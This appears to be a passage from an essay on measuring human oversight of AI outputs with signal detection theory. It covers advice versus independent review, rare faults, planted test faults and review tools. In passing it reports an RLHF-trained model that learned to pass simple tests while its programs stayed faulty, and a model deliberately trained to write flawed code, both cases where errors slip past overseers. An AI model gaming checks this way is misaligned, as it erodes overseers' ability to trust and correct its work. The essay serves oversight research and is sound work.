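Berger and colleagues simulated the independent arrangement with more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. That arrangement was right more often in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points on average. Explaining the AI's answer usually did not close the gap, and it did not consistently improve people's d′ or make them more willing to take advice.

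The arrangements differ in how they settle disagreements. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. In the independent arrangement, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. With wrong advice as the signal, these figures give the following results.

| Who decides | H | F | d′ | c |
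|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the AI's advice | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.43 | −0.63 |
| Second person, judging independently | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

People who received advice differed from the second person mainly in their criterion, since the second person was hardly more sensitive. Berger and colleagues' abstract instead attributes the weaker results of advice to people's inability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, though they mention elsewhere that people take too little advice. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, so rejecting most of its answers reduced accuracy. If the advised people had kept their d′ of 0.43 but used the second person's criterion, they would have been right in about 61% of disagreements instead of 52%. These are averages over very different tasks, and the relative importance of sensitivity and criterion varied among them.

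The independent arrangement was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, but when the AI was wrong, this arrangement was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with advice. On this evidence, an organisation that wants as many correct decisions as possible should prefer the independent arrangement, but one that employs people mainly to stop the AI's mistakes might not.

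Independent judgement also requires people who can do the task themselves. In the hotel-review dataset, people were only 51% correct without help, and independent judgement did worse than some forms of explained advice. An advanced model may work on problems that few people can solve in the time available. A second opinion then adds little, because combining people's judgements multiplies the sensitivity they already have, as it does in panels of raters judging authorship.

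### When one output in a hundred is faulty

Most experiments on authorship use equal numbers of AI and human texts, whereas an advanced model may fail only rarely. If a model produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, an overseer with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion would catch 77 faults and raise about 2,240 false alarms. Only one flag in 30 would be a real fault. At ten minutes per flag, finding the 77 faults would take nearly 390 hours.

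This overseer is 77% accurate, while someone who accepts everything without looking is 99% accurate. The criterion that maximises accuracy is

c = ln(99)/1.5 = 3.06.

At that point the overseer catches about one fault and raises about one false alarm. Rewarding overseers for accuracy therefore encourages them to approve nearly everything.

The best criterion depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

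| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Best c | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.06 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 22 | 112 |
| 99 | 0 | 77 | 2,240 |
| 1,000 | −1.54 | 99 | 7,780 |

A neutral criterion is best only if missing a fault is about 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Some failures are that serious. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, a study of pill recognition, notes that a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could lead to a patient getting the wrong medicine. But the same overseer might also check the wording of letters, where a miss does little more harm than an unnecessary correction. Using one criterion for both jobs would waste time on the letters or let dangerous prescriptions through.

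Better models make oversight harder in one respect. If only ten of the 10,000 outputs are faulty and the overseer judges them as before, the overseer catches about eight faults but still raises more than 2,260 false alarms. Only about one flag in 300 is real. An overseer who goes through hundreds of false alarms between faults has good reason to accept more outputs, and may do so without anyone deciding that it is worth the risk.

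Greater sensitivity helps at any base rate. If the organisation can tolerate only 100 false alarms among the 10,000 outputs, an overseer with a d′ of 1.5 catches 21 of the 100 faults, while one with a d′ of 3 catches 75.

### Measuring overseers with known faults

An organisation cannot set a sensible criterion without knowing how its overseers perform. It should report their H and F, as it would for an automatic detector, because a statement that a person reviewed every output does not provide these rates. It should also report d′ and c to show whether a problem calls for better evidence or a different criterion.

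F is fairly easy to estimate when faults are rare, because almost all outputs are sound and the overall flag rate is therefore close to F. In the example, the overseer flags 23.2% of all outputs, and F is 22.7%. H is much harder to estimate, since nobody knows about the faults that the overseer missed. The organisation can measure H by inserting known faults among the ordinary outputs and recording how many the overseer flags. It must remove these planted faults before they reach anyone who would act on them. With 100 planted faults and an H of 0.77, the 95% interval for H extends about 8 percentage points either way.

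The planted faults have to resemble real ones. Wen and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who used a probe of internal activations to find flawed programs by a model deliberately trained to write them. The probe separated flawed programs from sound ones with an AUC of 0.993, equivalent to a d′ of about 3.5. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on the errors of their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than chance. People who catch obvious planted mistakes may likewise miss the mistakes a model makes on its own. Faults that earlier reviewers missed would make a better test than invented ones.

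Planting too many faults can distort the criterion. If overseers learn that a tenth of the outputs in a test are faulty, they will probably be more suspicious than in ordinary work, and the test will overstate H. The faults should therefore be rare and appear unannounced during normal work, even though it will then take longer to collect enough of them.

The organisation also needs to repeat the test when the model changes. An overseer's F can stay steady while H falls sharply, as happened to one of Russell and colleagues' experts, so fewer flags might mean that the new model makes fewer mistakes or that its mistakes are harder to see.

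Regulators face the same choice between easy and informative tests. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways to test compliance with the oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while empirical tests take far more resources because people oversee AI in so many different settings. A checklist can confirm that an overseer has a button for rejecting an output, but measuring how often the overseer presses it when necessary requires a test with known faults.

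### Time, tools and context

A reasonable objection is that professional overseers have advantages over people who glance at a short text. They may know the subject, have hours to investigate, run programs, consult records and question the model. All of these can supply evidence that is not in the text.

The potential gain is large, because independent sources of evidence combine as independent raters do. Suppose that reading an output gives a d′ of 1.5 and an independent test gives a d′ of 2. With ideal weighting, the two together give a d′ of 2.5, and an overseer who can accept 100 false alarms catches 57 faults instead of the 21 caught by reading alone. A second model's verdict could serve as such a test, although its explanation may be a poor guide to the cues it used, as GPT-5's explanations were in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

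Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage or could run the program, which makes their results more relevant to oversight than most experiments on authorship. They spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they still made more mistakes. The training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, and the evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. Once a model has learned to pass a check, passing it is no longer much evidence that the work is correct, so an overseer needs some tests that were not used in training. Ten minutes is much less than a careful code review would take, and the experiment cannot show what evaluators would have found in a day.

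Expertise and independent assessment may not be enough either. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which physicians oversaw a diagnostic system. Having them assess cases independently did not improve their oversight, and the results suggest that physicians may find malfunctions difficult to detect. The paper notes that training for the role or more information about the patient might help. It also suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to find malfunctions, because they can monitor a system across many cases.

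Monitoring many cases helps for the same reason that judging many texts from one source does. A malfunction that shifts each output too slightly for a physician to notice may be obvious across 100 outputs. Monitoring more cases does not help detect an isolated error, which leaves no pattern across them.

Organisations can measure how much their own tools and working conditions help reviewers. For example, they could randomly assign outputs with planted faults to review with or without an additional tool, then compare the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F). If the judgements are independent, about 150 faults in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.5 in d′. As with training, an increase in H alone could just mean that reviewers have become more suspicious.
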